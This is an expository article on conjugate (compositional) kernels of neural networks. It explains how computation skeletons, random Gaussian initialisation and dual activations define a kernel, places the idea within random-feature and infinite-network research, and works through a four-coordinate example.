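# How a neural network's architecture and random initial weights define a kernel space

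## Background: networks, kernels and random features

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which usually have random values when training starts. The network's architecture, chosen before training, specifies which units connect to which and what each unit does with its input. Daniely, Frostig and Singer showed in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks* (2017, first released in 2016) that the architecture and the random weights together determine a kernel, which is a measure of similarity between two inputs. Every kernel defines a space of functions and a measure of how complicated each function is. A large random network approximates its kernel closely enough that adjusting only the last layer is enough to approximate the simple functions in that space.

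Kernels have a good learning theory, which neural networks mostly lack. For a kernel, one can calculate in advance how many examples suffice, and an efficient algorithm finds the best fit. These guarantees also apply to a trained network that behaves like its kernel, but some of them no longer apply if training does something the kernel cannot do.

### Networks and training

A feed-forward network is a directed graph without cycles. Numbers enter at the input nodes and flow towards the outputs. Each node in between, a neuron or hidden unit, takes a weighted sum of the values that arrive and passes the sum through a fixed function, its activation function. In symbols, neuron $v$ computes

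$$h_v(x) = \sigma_v\Big(\sum_{u \to v} w_{uv}\, h_u(x)\Big),$$

where $w_{uv}$ is the weight on the connection from $u$ to $v$. Many networks also add a constant, the bias, inside the bracket. The most common activation is the ReLU, $\max(0,z)$. Older networks favoured S-shaped "sigmoidal" functions such as $\tanh$. Without some bend in the activation, the whole network would collapse into a single linear function.

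Neurons usually come in layers. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every value from the layer below. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives only a small patch of values, such as a few neighbouring pixels, and neurons at different positions normally share the same weights. The output layer only takes weighted sums, so a network consists of hidden layers that turn the input into a list of numbers (the representation), followed by a linear function of that list.

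Training requires a loss, which measures how poorly the prediction $\hat y$ matches the correct answer $y$. The squared loss is $(\hat y-y)^2$. For labels of $+1$ and $-1$, a common choice is the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-\hat y y)$. The aim is a small average loss on new examples, but the learner is trained on only a finite sample.

The usual training algorithm is stochastic gradient descent, which Daniely (2017) writes out in generic form in *SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network*. The algorithm first draws every weight independently from a Gaussian with mean zero. The Gaussian is narrower for neurons with more incoming connections, so that the average square of each neuron's output starts at 1 at every depth. Each step then takes a fresh small batch of examples, computes the gradient of their loss with respect to all the weights, and subtracts a small multiple of that gradient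 from the weights.

It is not obvious that gradient descent can train a neural network well, because the loss is not a convex function of the weights. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum. The two-layer network $f(x)=w_2w_1x$, trained to output 1 at $x=1$, has squared loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2$. This loss is zero at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ but 1 at their midpoint, $(0,0)$, so it is not convex. The gradient is also zero at $(0,0)$, so gradient descent started there would never move. If $w_1$ is frozen at a non-zero value, the loss becomes a parabola in $w_2$, with one minimum. Similarly, in a network of any size, fitting the last layer is a convex problem if the hidden layers are frozen and the loss is convex in the network's output.

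### Kernels, their spaces and their norms

Formally, a kernel is a function $\kappa(x,x')$ of two inputs such that, for any inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and any real numbers $c_1,\dots,c_m$,

$$\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\, \kappa(x_i,x_j) \ge 0.$$

Mathematicians call such a table of values positive semi-definite. Equivalently, a function $\kappa$ is a kernel exactly when there is a feature map $\Phi$, which turns each input into a vector, such that $\kappa(x,x')=\langle\Phi(x),\Phi(x')\rangle$. The vectors may have infinitely many coordinates, in which case they belong to a Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional version of Euclidean space.

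A small example has only three coordinates. Let the inputs be vectors in the plane, and let the kernel be the square of their inner product. Then

$$(x_1y_1+x_2y_2)^2 = x_1^2y_1^2 + 2x_1x_2\,y_1y_2 + x_2^2y_2^2,$$

which is the inner product of $\Phi(x)=(x_1^2,\ \sqrt2\,x_1x_2,\ x_2^2)$ with $\Phi(y)$.

The kernel space is the set of all functions that are linear in the features, $f(x)=\langle v,\Phi(x)\rangle$. Here these are the functions $ax_1^2+bx_1x_2+cx_2^2$, so the space excludes even a function as simple as $x_1$. The norm of $f$ is the length of the shortest $v$ that produces it. The function $x_1x_2$ is $1/\sqrt2$ times the second feature, so its norm is $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. The function $x_1^2-x_2^2$ has norm $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41.

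Whether a function counts as simple, in the sense of having a small norm, depends on the kernel. For example, the average of the plain inner product and its square, $\tfrac12\langle x,y\rangle+\tfrac12\langle x,y\rangle^2$, is also a kernel. Its space contains $x_1$, with norm $\sqrt2$, while the space of $\langle x,y\rangle^2$ alone does not. The norm of $x_1x_2$ is 1 under the averaged kernel, compared with 0.71 under $\langle x,y\rangle^2$.

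There is a geometric way to read the norm. For every function in the space,

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le \|f\|\cdot\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|.$$

A function with a small norm cannot change much between two inputs whose feature vectors are close together. If the kernel is normalised, so that $\kappa(x,x)=1$ for every input, the squared distance between the feature vectors of $x$ and $x'$ is $2-2\kappa(x,x')$. A small-norm function therefore gives nearly equal outputs for inputs with high similarity, where $\kappa(x,x')$ is close to 1. A good kernel for a task gives high similarity to inputs with similar answers.

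### Why learning theorists like kernels

Fitting a function from a kernel space means fitting the vector $v$. The prediction depends linearly on $v$, so with a convex loss the problem is convex, just like training only the last layer of a network. The problem can be solved even with infinitely many features. Kar and Karnick (2012) explain in *Random Feature Maps for Dot Product Kernels* that the best $v$ for the standard methods is always a weighted sum of the training points' feature vectors. The computer needs only the kernel values between pairs of inputs, so it can use the "kernel trick" of working with those values without ever writing out a feature vector.

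The other attraction is a bound on the number of examples. Call a loss $L$-Lipschitz if moving the prediction by some amount moves the loss by at most $L$ times as much (the hinge loss has $L=1$). For a normalised kernel and a convex $L$-Lipschitz loss, about

$$\left(\frac{LM}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

examples are enough for stochastic gradient descent to reach an expected loss within $\epsilon$ of the best function of norm at most $M$. Daniely quotes this as well known, and adds that no algorithm with the same guarantee can use fewer examples, apart from a constant factor.

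The proof is short. Start at $v=0$ and take one gradient step, of size $\eta$, per fresh example. Each gradient has length at most $L$, since the feature vectors have length 1. Let $v^*$ be the best vector of length at most $M$, so the squared distance from $v$ to $v^*$ is at most $M^2$ at the start. Convexity implies that each step changes this squared distance by at most $-2\eta$ times the excess loss on that example, plus $\eta^2L^2$. A squared distance cannot fall below zero, so after $T$ steps the average excess loss is at most

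$$\frac{M^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta L^2}{2}.$$

The best choice of $\eta$ makes this $LM/\sqrt T$, which equals $\epsilon$ when $T=(LM/\epsilon)^2$. Averaging the vectors $v$ from the $T$ steps gives the final predictor.

The number of examples needed depends on the norm bound $M$, but not directly on the input dimension or the number of features, which may be infinite. With $L=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, competing with functions of norm 10 takes about 10,000 examples, and competing with functions of norm 100 takes about a million. If the norm of the target function grows exponentially with the size of the input, so does the number of examples, and the guarantee is useless in practice. The guarantee is also only relative to the best function of norm at most $M$, so if all such functions predict badly, the learner may too.

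### Random features

The kernel trick scales poorly to large training sets. A training set of $m$ examples has a table of $m^2$ kernel values, and each prediction may require comparing the new input with a large part of the training set. In 2007, Rahimi and Recht's *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* proposed replacing the kernel's feature map with a short list of random functions whose inner product approximates the kernel, and training an ordinary linear predictor on their outputs.

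Their main construction covers kernels $\kappa(x,y)$ that depend only on the difference $x-y$. By Bochner's theorem, every continuous kernel of this type is the Fourier transform of a non-negative measure, and with the right scaling that measure is a probability distribution $p$. Each random feature has the form $\sqrt2\cos(\omega\cdot x+b)$, where the vector $\omega$ is drawn from $p$ and the angle $b$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$. For any two inputs $x$ and $y$, the expected product of their features is exactly $\kappa(x,y)$. The product from a single draw is very noisy, so one averages the products over many draws.

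Rahimi and Recht bound the error of a variant that uses a cosine and a sine for each random vector. With $D$ random vectors, the probability that the estimate differs from the kernel value by $\epsilon$ or more at a given pair of inputs is at most $2\exp(-D\epsilon^2/2)$. With a thousand vectors, the estimate is therefore within 0.1 of the kernel value with a probability of at least 98.6%. To keep the error below $\epsilon$ at all pairs in a bounded region at once, $D$ has to grow like $d/\epsilon^2$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $d$ is the input dimension.

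In Rahimi and Recht's experiments, the method was fast and usually accurate. On a census-based classification task with 32,000 examples, 500 random vectors gave 14.9% error after 9 seconds of training, compared with 15.1% after 7 minutes for an exact kernel method. But on a forest-cover dataset with 522,000 examples, 5,000 vectors gave 11.6% error, while the exact method reached 2.2% after 44 hours. Rahimi and Recht attribute the difference to the task, where memorising local detail helps more than smooth interpolation. A second type of random feature in the same paper, based on randomly placed grids, matched the 2.2% in 25 minutes, which shows that accuracy can depend on the type of random feature used.

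Kar and Karnick later extended the idea to kernels that depend on the inner product $\langle x,y\rangle$, including polynomial ones. They start with a vector $\omega$ of random signs, for which the expected value of $(\omega\cdot x)(\omega\cdot y)$ is $\langle x,y\rangle$. Multiplying two independent projections of the same input gives a random feature for the squared inner product in the earlier example.

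The random feature $\sqrt2\cos(\omega\cdot x+b)$ is a neuron, since it applies an activation function, here a cosine, to a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias. For the Gaussian kernel, $\kappa(x,y)=\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2)$, the distribution $p$ of $\omega$ is also Gaussian, so Rahimi and Recht's method is a network with one hidden layer of fixed, random Gaussian weights and a trained output layer.

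### Random networks before 2016

Rahimi and Recht looked for random features to match a given kernel. Earlier researchers had worked in the opposite direction, starting from a random network to find which kernel it leads to.

Neal (1996), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, a chapter that began as a technical report by Neal (1994), came to this from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian has to choose a probability distribution over the weights before seeing any data, but the weights of a network mean little by themselves. What matters is the distribution over functions that they imply. Take a network with one hidden layer of $H$ units,

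$$f(x)=b+\sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\,h(x;u_j),$$

where $u_j$ holds the incoming weights of unit $j$. Make all the weights random and independent, and let the variance of each output weight $v_j$ shrink like $1/H$. The output is then a sum of many small independent terms, and by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as $H$ grows. The values at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian too, which makes $f$ a Gaussian process. Its covariance between two inputs is, apart from constants, the average of $h(x;u)\,h(x';u)$ over random $u$, and that average is a kernel. Neal also remarked on networks with several hidden layers, but the Gaussian limit for one hidden layer is what later authors built on.

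Neal had shown that the limit exists but gave no formula for its covariance. In *Computing with infinite networks* (NIPS 1996, often cited as 1997), Williams gave exact formulas for networks with a single fully connected hidden layer of either sigmoidal or Gaussian units. For long input vectors, the sigmoidal formula reduces to about $1-2\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the inputs. This value falls from 1 for parallel inputs to $-1$ for opposite ones. The formulas made it possible to compute an infinite network's predictions exactly, which Williams noted may be easier than working with a finite network. In small simulations with a single input, a finite network typically needed hundreds of hidden units to perform like the infinite one, though sometimes ten were enough.

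Depth came with Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, in 2009. They calculated the kernels for a family of activations that includes the step function and the ReLU. For inputs of length 1 at angle $\theta$, the ReLU kernel is

$$\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

Treating the result as the cosine of a new angle and applying the formula again imitates a second layer. Two perpendicular inputs have similarity 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two. Cho and Saul used these kernels in support vector machines, a standard kernel classifier, and on two image tasks the multilayer versions often beat the single-layer ones. They motivated the repeated formula by analogy with a deep network, but did not bound how wide a real network must be to match it. Their networks were fully connected. They wanted to build in convolutional structure but wrote that it was not obvious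 how.

Other researchers proposed kernels for convolutional networks over the next few years. But according to Daniely and colleagues, the proofs that a finite random network approximates its kernel still covered only fully connected networks with a single hidden layer. Nobody had a general method for deriving a kernel from an arbitrary architecture and proving that the random network approximates it.

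### The puzzle in 2016

By this time, theorists had a decent understanding of what neural networks can express and when they generalize. Networks of moderate size can express essentially any function that a computer can compute efficiently, and a good fit on the training examples carries over to new data when there are enough examples relative to the size of the network. But theorists could not explain why gradient descent finds good weights.

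Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are learning problems that a small two-layer network can solve perfectly but on which no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than guessing. Daniely concludes that it is probably impossible to prove that gradient descent learns every function a network can express, so any positive theorem has to be about a smaller class of functions. He also observes that, with a few isolated exceptions, every class then known to be efficiently learnable was either linear over some fixed set of features, as a kernel space is, or contained in a class that was.

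Expressive power does not explain the choice of architecture either. Fully connected networks with one hidden layer can represent the functions needed to recognise objects in images, but they do worse at the task than convolutional networks. Practitioners also start training from random weights of a carefully chosen size. Daniely and colleagues point to evidence that success depends on this, but the worst-case theorems do not account for it. This leaves unexplained why training from random weights works so well when training is intractable in the worst case, and what the architecture contributes.

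## How a skeleton defines a family of networks and a kernel

To work out what the architecture contributes, Daniely and colleagues define a computation skeleton, which specifies a wiring pattern and activation functions but no weights or layer widths. Replacing each node with a group of neurons turns the skeleton into a network. The skeleton also defines one kernel for the whole architecture, built by giving each node a kernel computed from those of the nodes below it. A short calculation with Gaussian random variables connects the network to the kernel.

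### Inputs and skeletons

An input is a list of $n$ unit vectors in $d$-dimensional space, $x=(x^1,\dots,x^n)$, called its "coordinates". Most data can be put into this format. A yes/no feature is a coordinate with $d=1$, equal to $+1$ or $-1$. A category out of $d$ possibilities is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and a word can be a unit vector of moderate dimension. For a pixel or a sound sample with a value $t$ between $-1$ and 1, Daniely and colleagues use a point on the circle, $(\sin\frac{\pi t}{2},\cos\frac{\pi t}{2})$. Two pixels with values $s$ and $t$ then have inner product $\cos\frac{\pi(s-t)}{2}$, which is 1 if they are equal and $-1$ if one is fully dark and the other fully bright.

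A computation skeleton $\mathcal S$ is a directed graph without cycles. It has one input node per coordinate, a single output node, and an activation function at every node other than the inputs. A network is also a labelled graph of this kind, and with its weights it is one particular function. Daniely and colleagues use a skeleton to represent a whole family of networks.

Skeletons are also much smaller than networks. In a fully connected layer, all neurons receive the same inputs and apply the same activation, so the skeleton needs only one node for the entire layer. A convolutional layer needs one node for each position of its window. If the window covers $w$ coordinates and moves $s$ coordinates at a time (the stride), $q$ nodes cover $n=s(q-1)+w$ inputs. For example, four inputs with windows of width 2 and stride 1 need three nodes, for coordinates 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4.

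Edges may also skip layers. In one of the paper's examples, a node combines the results of local windows, further nodes receive both the local results and the combined result, and a last node combines everything again. Another example is shaped like a network that turns one sequence into another, as in translation.

### From a skeleton to a network

The $r$-fold realisation of a skeleton is the network that results from the following replacements:

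- Each input node becomes $d$ input neurons, one for each number in that coordinate's vector.
- Each other node becomes $r$ neurons, all with that node's activation function.
- Each edge from $u$ to $v$ becomes a full set of connections, from every neuron of $u$ to every neuron of $v$.

The network makes predictions through $k$ additional linear output neurons, each connected to all $r$ copies of the skeleton's output node. These copies therefore form the last hidden layer, not the network's output.

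The width $r$ is the number of hidden units in a fully connected layer and the number of channels in a convolutional layer. For example, we can add a node to the four-input skeleton that receives all three windows. With $d=1$ and $r=100$, the windows become 300 neurons with two incoming weights each, and the new node becomes 100 neurons with 300 incoming weights each. With one linear output, the network has 30,700 weights, while the skeleton has eight nodes at any width.

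### Random weights

All the weights start as independent Gaussians with mean zero, and the choice of their variances depends on how large the activations' outputs are. An activation $\sigma$ is normalised if $\mathbb E\,\sigma(X)^2=1$ for a standard Gaussian $X$. The ordinary ReLU has a mean square of $\tfrac12$ because it sets negative inputs to zero, so its normalised version is $\sqrt2\max(0,z)$.

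Suppose that $m$ nodes of the skeleton feed into node $v$, and that all activations are normalised. Then a weight into a neuron of $v$ has variance

$$\frac1m \ \text{ from an input neuron,}\qquad \frac1{rm}\ \text{ from a hidden neuron.}$$

This keeps the signal at a constant size. With the values in the layers below held fixed, the weighted sum in a neuron of $v$, called its pre-activation, is Gaussian, and its variance is the average of $q_u$ over the $m$ incoming nodes $u$. For an input node, $q_u$ is the squared length of the coordinate, which is 1. For a hidden node, $q_u$ is the mean square of its $r$ neurons' outputs. So pre-activations in the first hidden layer have variance exactly 1, and a normalised activation gives outputs with an expected square of 1. The pre-activation variance in the next layer is therefore 1 in expectation.

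For the ReLU, the expected square is exactly 1 at every depth, because the mean square of a ReLU's output is proportional to the variance of its input. Other activations lack this proportionality, so from the second hidden layer on, their expected square is only close to 1. It gets closer as $r$ grows and $q_u$ stabilizes.

The 2017 version of the paper has a misprint in its definition of the random weights, which multiplies the variance of weights from hidden neurons by an extra factor $d$. Pre-activations in a layer fed only by hidden neurons would then have variance $d$ instead of 1. The factor is absent from the same paper's definition for networks with biases and from Daniely's later restatement. The 2016 conference version by Daniely and colleagues instead sets the variance to one over the number of incoming neurons, which gives the first hidden layer's pre-activations a variance of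 $1/d$. Neither problem affects inputs with $d=1$.

The scheme is close to what practitioners already did. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (Martens, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) traces the history of the common rules. The classical rule, from 1998, sets the variance to $1/k$ for a neuron with $k$ incoming connections. For plain ReLU networks, He and colleagues proposed $2/k$ in 2015 to compensate for the ReLU's mean square of $\tfrac12$. Daniely and colleagues' formula gives the same $2/k$ for a ReLU without the factor $\sqrt2$, and the corresponding correction for any other activation. A third rule, by Glorot and Bengio, uses $2/(k+k')$, where $k'$ is the number of neurons in the receiving layer. Martens and colleagues note that the signal shrinks under this rule if widths alternate between some number and its double. Every two layers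 multiply the variance by $8/9$, so less than 0.3% of it is left after 100 layers.

### The dual activation

Now feed two inputs, $x$ and $y$, to the same random neuron in the first hidden layer. The neuron applies the same weights to both, so its two pre-activations are correlated. Each has variance 1, and their correlation is

$$\rho=\frac1m\sum_i\langle x^i,y^i\rangle,$$

where the sum is over the $m$ coordinates that the neuron receives. The expected product of the neuron's two outputs depends on the inputs only through $\rho$. Daniely and colleagues call it the dual activation:

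$$\hat\sigma(\rho)=\mathbb E\,\sigma(X)\,\sigma(Y),$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are standard Gaussians with correlation $\rho$. Daniely's later paper uses the name "conjugate activation" for the same function.

The step function is the simplest non-linear case. Its normalised version outputs $\sqrt2$ for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, so the product of the outputs for $X$ and $Y$ is 2 if both are positive and 0 if not. If $\rho=\cos\theta$, the probability that both are positive is $(\pi-\theta)/2\pi$, so $\hat\sigma(\rho)=1-\theta/\pi$.

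The dual is easy to find at $\rho=1$ and $\rho=0$ for any activation. When $\rho=1$, $X$ and $Y$ are equal, so $\hat\sigma(1)=\mathbb E\,\sigma(X)^2$, which is 1 for a normalised activation. When $\rho=0$, they are independent, so $\hat\sigma(0)$ is the square of the activation's mean. An activation with a non-zero mean, such as the ReLU, therefore gives a positive similarity even to perpendicular inputs.

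### The kernel, node by node

In deeper layers, the neurons receive the outputs of other neurons. With the layers below held fixed, the correlation between the two pre-activations of a neuron of $v$ is (for a wide network, where the variances are close to 1) about

$$\frac1m\sum_{u\to v}\Big(\frac1r\sum_{j=1}^r h_{u,j}(x)\,h_{u,j}(y)\Big),$$

where $h_{u,j}$ is the output of the $j$-th neuron of node $u$. The inner sum is an average over many random neurons of the same type. In a wide network such an average is close to a fixed number, by the law of large numbers. Calling that number $\kappa_u(x,y)$ and putting it in place of the average gives a recursion with no randomness in it. For the input node of coordinate $i$,

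$$\kappa_v(x,y)=\langle x^i,y^i\rangle,$$

and for every other node,

$$\kappa_v(x,y)=\hat\sigma_v\Big(\frac1{|\mathrm{in}(v)|}\sum_{u\to v}\kappa_u(x,y)\Big),$$

where $|\mathrm{in}(v)|$ is the number of skeleton nodes that feed into $v$. In words, one averages the incoming kernels and applies the dual activation. The kernel of the output node is the kernel of the whole skeleton, $\kappa_{\mathcal S}$. This is the conjugate kernel, also known as the compositional kernel.

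The width $r$ does not appear in the recursion, so all realisations of a skeleton share one kernel. Each random network also has its own empirical kernel, the average product of its last hidden layer's outputs on the two inputs. How wide the network must be for the two kernels to agree depends on the depth and the activation.

For a skeleton with a single hidden node, the recursion applies the dual $\hat\sigma$ once and gives the kernels that Neal, Williams, and Cho and Saul studied for wide one-layer networks. For a chain of fully connected nodes, it applies $\hat\sigma$ once per layer, which justifies Cho and Saul's repeated formula for deeper networks.

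Biases need only a small change. Choose a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1, multiply all the weight variances by $1-\beta$, and give each neuron a Gaussian bias with variance $\beta$. The pre-activations still have variance 1. The neuron adds the same bias for both inputs, which raises their correlation, and the recursion becomes

$$\kappa_v(x,y)=\hat\sigma_v\Big((1-\beta)\,\frac1{|\mathrm{in}(v)|}\sum_{u\to v}\kappa_u(x,y)+\beta\Big).$$

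With $\beta=0$ this is the earlier formula. With $\beta=1$ the network ignores its input, and all pairs have similarity 1.

### Calculating the dual

The definition of $\hat\sigma$ is a two-dimensional integral, but there is an easier way to compute it. The method uses the Hermite polynomials, which are the natural polynomials for Gaussian variables. The first few, in normalised form, are

$$h_0(z)=1,\qquad h_1(z)=z,\qquad h_2(z)=\frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_3(z)=\frac{z^3-3z}{\sqrt6}.$$

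For a standard Gaussian $X$, the expected value of $h_i(X)h_j(X)$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. Any activation with a finite mean square is a sum of these polynomials, $\sigma=\sum_i a_ih_i$, with coefficients $a_i=\mathbb E\,\sigma(X)h_i(X)$.

To find the dual, one needs the expected value of $h_i(X)h_j(Y)$ when $X$ and $Y$ have correlation $\rho$. All the Hermite polynomials appear together in the expansion

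$$e^{tz-t^2/2}=\sum_i\frac{t^i}{\sqrt{i!}}\,h_i(z).$$

Take this at $z=X$, take it again at $z=Y$ with $s$ in place of $t$, and multiply. Since $tX+sY$ is Gaussian with variance $t^2+s^2+2\rho st$, the expected value of the product is

$$\mathbb E\, e^{tX+sY}\,e^{-(t^2+s^2)/2}=e^{\rho st}=\sum_i\frac{\rho^i s^i t^i}{i!}.$$

Only terms with equal powers of $s$ and $t$ appear on the right. Comparing coefficients gives $\mathbb E\,h_i(X)h_i(Y)=\rho^i$, and zero for two different polynomials. All the cross terms in $\mathbb E\,\sigma(X)\sigma(Y)$ therefore vanish, leaving

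$$\hat\sigma(\rho)=\sum_i a_i^2\,\rho^i.$$

The coefficients of the dual are the squares of the activation's Hermite coefficients, so they are never negative. For a normalised activation, they sum to $\hat\sigma(1)=1$.

This also proves that the recursion always produces a kernel. Averages and products of kernels are kernels, and the features of a product of two kernels are all the products of one feature from each. So powers of a kernel, and sums of those powers with non-negative coefficients, are also kernels. If $\Phi$ is the feature map of the averaged kernel, then the features after applying $\hat\sigma$ are the constant $a_0$, $a_1$ times each feature in $\Phi$, $a_2$ times each product of two features in $\Phi$, and so on.

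For some activations, the dual is easier to find from the derivative. Since $h_i' = \sqrt i\,h_{i-1}$, the dual of $\sigma'$ is the derivative of the dual of $\sigma$. The derivative of the scaled ReLU $\sqrt2\max(0,x)$ is $\sqrt2$ times the step function, and its dual is $1-\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. Integrating this gives the dual of the scaled ReLU up to a constant, which is the squared mean of $\sqrt2\max(0,X)$, or $1/\pi$.

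The table lists the five activations for which Daniely and colleagues give duals in their summary, with two sample values of each.

| Activation (normalised) | Dual $\hat\sigma(\rho)$ | Start of the series | Type of kernel | $\hat\sigma(0)$ | $\hat\sigma(0.5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, $z$ | $\rho$ | $\rho$ | linear | 0 | 0.500 |
| Second Hermite, $\frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2}$ | $\rho^2$ | $\rho^2$ | polynomial | 0 | 0.250 |
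| Step, $\sqrt2$ if $z\ge0$, else 0 | $1-\frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}$ | $\frac12+\frac{\rho}{\pi}+\frac{\rho^3}{6\pi}+\dots$ | arc-cosine, order 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| ReLU, $\sqrt2\max(0,z)$ | $\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+(\pi-\arccos\rho)\rho}{\pi}$ | $\frac1\pi+\frac\rho2+\frac{\rho^2}{2\pi}+\frac{\rho^4}{24\pi}+\dots$ | arc-cosine, order 1 | 0.318 | 0.609 |
| Exponential, $e^{z-1}$ | $e^{\rho-1}$ | $\frac1e+\frac\rho e+\frac{\rho^2}{2e}+\dots$ | Gaussian | 0.368 | 0.607 |

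Both versions of the paper mistakenly print the exponential activation as $e^{z-2}$. Its mean square is $e^{-4}\cdot e^{2}=e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, so it is not normalised. The mean square of $e^{z-1}$ is $e^{-2}\cdot e^2=1$, and its dual is the $e^{\rho-1}$ that the paper gives. The paper makes the same mistake in the general form $Ce^{az}$, where the normalising constant should be $e^{-a^2}$, not $e^{-2a^2}$. The derivation never uses the constant, so the resulting dual is correct.

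If $x$ and $y$ are single unit vectors, then $\rho-1=-\|x-y\|^2/2$, and the exponential's dual is the Gaussian kernel. Rahimi and Recht approximated this kernel with random cosines, so very different activations can lead to the same kernel on the sphere. The dual depends only on the squares of the Hermite coefficients, so $\sigma(z)$, $-\sigma(z)$ and $\sigma(-z)$ all have the same dual. For example, the ReLU $\max(0,z)$ and its reflection $\max(0,-z)$ give the same kernel.

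One can also choose the dual first and then find an activation that has it. This works for any power series whose coefficients are non-negative and have a finite sum, because the square roots of those coefficients are the Hermite coefficients of a suitable activation. The composition $\hat\sigma_2(\hat\sigma_1(\rho))$ is such a series, so a single layer with this dual has the same kernel as two consecutive fully connected layers with duals $\hat\sigma_1$ and $\hat\sigma_2$. Daniely and colleagues suggest that this could save a layer in practice, although the merged layer's activation may be an unfamiliar function.

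*Mehler's Formula, Branching Process, and Compositional Kernels of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) interprets the coefficients, which are non-negative and sum to 1, as the probabilities that an individual has 0, 1, 2, and so on children. With the ReLU, an individual has no children with probability 0.318, one with probability 0.5 and two with probability 0.159. If a family starts with one individual and every descendant reproduces by the same rule, the kernel of $L$ fully connected layers is the expected value of $\rho^{Z_L}$, where $Z_L$ is the number of individuals in generation $L$. For perpendicular inputs, $\rho=0$ and the kernel is the probability that the family has died out by generation $L$.

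### An example with four coordinates

Take inputs with four coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$, and use normalised ReLUs without biases. Compare

$$x=(1,1,1,1)$$

with each of

$$y=(1,1,-1,-1),\qquad z=(1,-1,1,-1).$$

Both $y$ and $z$ agree with $x$ in two places and disagree in two. In $y$ the agreements are next to each other, while in $z$ they alternate with the disagreements.

The first skeleton is one fully connected layer, a single node that receives all four coordinates. The products of the coordinates of $x$ and $y$ are $1,1,-1,-1$, with average 0. For $x$ and $z$ they are $1,-1,1,-1$, also with average 0. Both pairs therefore have the same similarity:

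$$\kappa(x,y)=\kappa(x,z)=\hat\sigma(0)=\frac1\pi\approx0.318.$$

The second skeleton has three nodes for the windows of width 2, followed by one node that receives all three. Each of the three window nodes averages two coordinate products and applies the ReLU's dual. The calculation uses the dual's values $\hat\sigma(1)=1$, $\hat\sigma(0)=0.318$ and $\hat\sigma(-1)=0$.

| Window | Average, $x$ with $y$ | After the dual | Average, $x$ with $z$ | After the dual |
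|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates 1–2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Coordinates 2–3 | 0 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Coordinates 3–4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Average of the three windows | | 0.439 | | 0.318 |

The top node applies the dual once more to the averages in the last row:

$$\kappa(x,y)=\hat\sigma(0.439)=\frac{0.898+0.890}{\pi}\approx0.569,$$

$$\kappa(x,z)=\hat\sigma(0.318)=\frac{0.948+0.603}{\pi}\approx0.494.$$

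In each numerator, the first number is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ and the second is $(\pi-\arccos\rho)\rho$.

Two fully connected layers would give $\hat\sigma(\hat\sigma(0))=0.494$ for both pairs, which is the value for $x$ and $z$ here. So the extra layer accounts for the rise from 0.318 to 0.494, and the windows account for the further rise to 0.569 for $x$ and $y$.

The windows have this effect because the ReLU's dual is convex. It maps averages of 1, 0 and $-1$ to 1, 0.318 and 0, so full agreement in a window raises the value above 0.318 by more than full disagreement lowers it. Neighbouring matches therefore add more to the similarity than the same number of scattered matches. If the activation were the identity, the dual would be a straight line and both pairs would have similarity 0 under either skeleton.

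The example also shows that a fully connected skeleton cannot represent the order of the coordinates. Swapping coordinates 2 and 3 turns $y$ into $z$ and leaves $x$ unchanged. A fully connected kernel depends only on the average over all coordinates, so its value stays the same when the coordinates of both inputs are reordered in the same way, for any activation and any number of layers. What a kernel depends on determines which functions have a small norm under each architecture.

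Adding biases with $\beta=0.1$ raises all the values but keeps their order. The fully connected layer then gives 0.370 for both pairs, and the skeleton with windows gives 0.622 for $x$ and $y$ and 0.565 for $x$ and $z$.

### What the skeleton leaves out

A skeleton assumes unit-length coordinates, independent weights, and neurons that each apply a function to one weighted sum. Real networks often break these assumptions, and some exceptions are easier to handle than others.

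For the ReLU, the expected product of the two outputs is the dual activation, evaluated at the correlation between the pre-activations, times their standard deviations, so the lengths factor out. This fails for an activation like $\tanh$, which flattens out for large inputs. Martens and colleagues therefore track the mean square of the signal for each input and the cosine between the two signals at each layer. They call the update rules for these the Q map and the C map, respectively. With a normalised activation and pre-activations of variance 1, a layer's C map is the dual activation.

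Residual networks add the input of a block of layers to its output, which skeletons don't appear to do. Adding two weighted sums with separate weights is the same as taking one weighted sum of all their inputs, and Martens and colleagues use this to include such additions in the kernel calculation. The average in the recursion may then need unequal weights, because if all the connections into a layer have the same variance, each group of neurons feeding into it counts in proportion to its width. The skeleton's variance rule avoids this by giving every incoming node the same total weight.

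Weight sharing is a bigger omission. The realisation of a convolutional skeleton has separate weights at every position, so the three windows in the example have 600 weights in total, where sharing would reduce them to 200. Daniely and colleagues write that their results extend easily to shared weights but do not work out the extension, and Daniely's later paper also mentions it without a proof. Martens and colleagues list the absence of shared weights as the main limitation of the 2016 approximation theorem.

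Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, worked out the kernel for shared weights in the limit of infinitely many channels. They found that sharing weights does not change the kernel if the network has no pooling, meaning that it never merges values from different positions before the output weights. The pre-activation at each position is a sum over the places in the window, and each place has its own independent weights. When the pre-activations of two inputs at the same position are multiplied, the products between different places therefore average to zero, whether or not another window reuses the same weights. Only the similarities between matching positions remain, and they follow the same recursion as in the skeleton.

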